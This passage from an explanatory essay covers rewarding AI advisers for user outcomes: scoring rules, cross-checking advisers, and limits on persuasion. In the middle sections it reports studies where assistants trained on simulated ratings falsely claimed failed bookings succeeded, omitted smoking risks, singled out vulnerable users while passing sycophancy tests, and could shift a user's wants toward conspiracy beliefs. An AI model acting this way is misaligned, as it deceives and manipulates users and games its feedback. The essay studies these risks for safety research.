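Oesterheld and Conitzer's remedy is to give the adviser shares in the result. An adviser who receives 1% of the baker's profit or loss wants her to have the highest expected payoff, however unpredictable it is. To learn what the adviser expects as well, the baker can sell shares at a rising price. For options with positive expected payoffs, one such rule pays

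m × y − m²/2,

where m is the payoff the adviser predicts and y is the actual payoff, both in thousands of dollars. If the true expected payoff is 25, predicting 25 earns 312.5 on average, while exaggerating it to 40 earns only 200. Recommending an option worth 10 earns at most 50. The adviser does best by recommending the better option and predicting its payoff honestly.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that never rewards a worse recommendation can strictly reward honesty about the recommended option's expected payoff, but not about the chance of any particular result. This favours rewarding an assistant in training for the user's payoff rather than for detailed predictions. However, a share of that payoff is a poor measure of decision value, because it can also pay an adviser who told the baker nothing useful.

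Shares also work only if the payoff includes everything that matters. An assistant rewarded on three months of sales would favour a discount over staff training that pays off in two years. An adviser may also have a separate interest, such as a commission. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) presents payment rules for such advisers. Chen and colleagues describe the rules as compensating the adviser when the decision-maker chooses something the adviser likes less.

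### Having advisers check each other

Competition between advisers can remove their preference for predictable options without randomising. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson rewards each of two advisers for being more accurate than the other. If they know the same things, an easy prediction helps both equally, so neither gains by steering the decision towards the more predictable option.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends this to what an adviser leaves out. A company choosing between its old software and an update values the four possible results at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

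| | Exceeds target (10) | Meets target (9) | Minor failure (5) | Major failure (0) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| Update | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

The company should keep the old software. But if an adviser reports only a combined chance of failure, and the company assumes minor and major failures are equally likely, the update appears to be the better choice, worth 7.83 compared with 7.10 for the old software. The adviser said nothing false, and the company can't tell from the summary that an important detail is missing.

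Hudson and colleagues prove that no reward for a single adviser can prevent this in general. They therefore let a second adviser split the categories further. If the extra detail changes the decision, the second adviser earns a bonus and the original adviser receives a penalty. The original adviser does best by giving the simplest summary that no further detail would overturn. In a variant, the original adviser can reply with more detail and cancel the penalty if the decision changes back. The team used this method to have language models choose a few tests that helped a weaker model judge computer code. The method rewards facts that matter to a choice, but the team hasn't tried it on people's own decisions.

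### Steering users and changing what they want

The most serious objection to training on later satisfaction is that an assistant can raise it by changing the user. If the baker's shop fails but months of conversation with the assistant have persuaded her that she never cared about money, she may still give its advice five stars.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on simulated users' ratings. The assistant learned to say that failed flight bookings had succeeded. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they did, which could raise their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. Collecting ratings after the choice would not have helped there,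 because the harm came even later.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them and treated everyone else normally. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. All the users were simulated, and the team calls the smoking set-up unrealistic. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to show whether manipulation gets worse. The study therefore shows that such training can produce manipulation, but it does not measure how often this would happen with real users.

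Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's wants should count when those wants change. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him one scores −100 by his present wants and +100 by a believer's. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at the time, three steps total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so an assistant trained on the total will convert him. If every step is scored by what he wants at the end, as in a hindsight rating, converting him scores +100 after a single step.

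If we judge an assistant only by what the user wanted at the start, a user who begins with an unhealthy habit of thought would get an assistant that keeps encouraging it, even if he would otherwise have outgrown it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which wants count and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious. Their most cautious proposal accepts an assistant only if it does at least as well as no assistant by every set of wants the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only an assistant that does nothing meets that standard.

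### Limits on persuasion, payoffs stated beforehand and held-out trials

Developers can try to limit how an assistant persuades. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in the booking example, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

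If users state their payoffs before getting advice, the assistant is no longer directly rewarded for changing their minds about what matters. The baker could say how much profit she wants, what a free weekend is worth to her and how large a loss she could bear. The developer would then score her results by that statement, even if she later claimed to be happy with less. But she may change her mind for good reasons, such as discovering that she enjoys running a small shop. A developer could therefore score the results by both her earlier and her later wants, and have someone review the advice when the two differ.

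Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, explains why raising the reward for good advice can't solve the problem. Advice should influence the decision, but not the evaluation that determines the adviser's own reward. Honest advice remains the adviser's best choice if

g > D + 2Lε,

where g is how much more honesty pays when the adviser can't influence the evaluation, D is the adviser's own stake in the decision, L is how much the reward depends on the evaluation, and ε is how far the advice can shift the evaluation's result.

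Suppose g is 3, D is 0 and L is 10. If the adviser can shift the evaluation by ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2 and the guarantee of honesty holds. At 0.2 it is 4, and the guarantee fails. Doubling the reward doesn't help, because it doubles both g and L, but basing a random half of the rewards on an independent audit halves ε. A later rating from someone who has spent months talking to the assistant could have a large ε, while a tax record should have a much smaller one.

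Developers can also run a randomised trial comparing the assistant with no assistant, measure results by payoffs that participants stated at the start, and keep those results out of training entirely. But an average can hide harm to a small group. If an assistant harms 2% of users by one SD each and leaves everyone else unaffected, the average effect is 0.02 SD, and a trial needs about 39,200 people per group to detect it reliably. If researchers can identify the vulnerable users in advance and enrol only them, about 16 per group would be enough.
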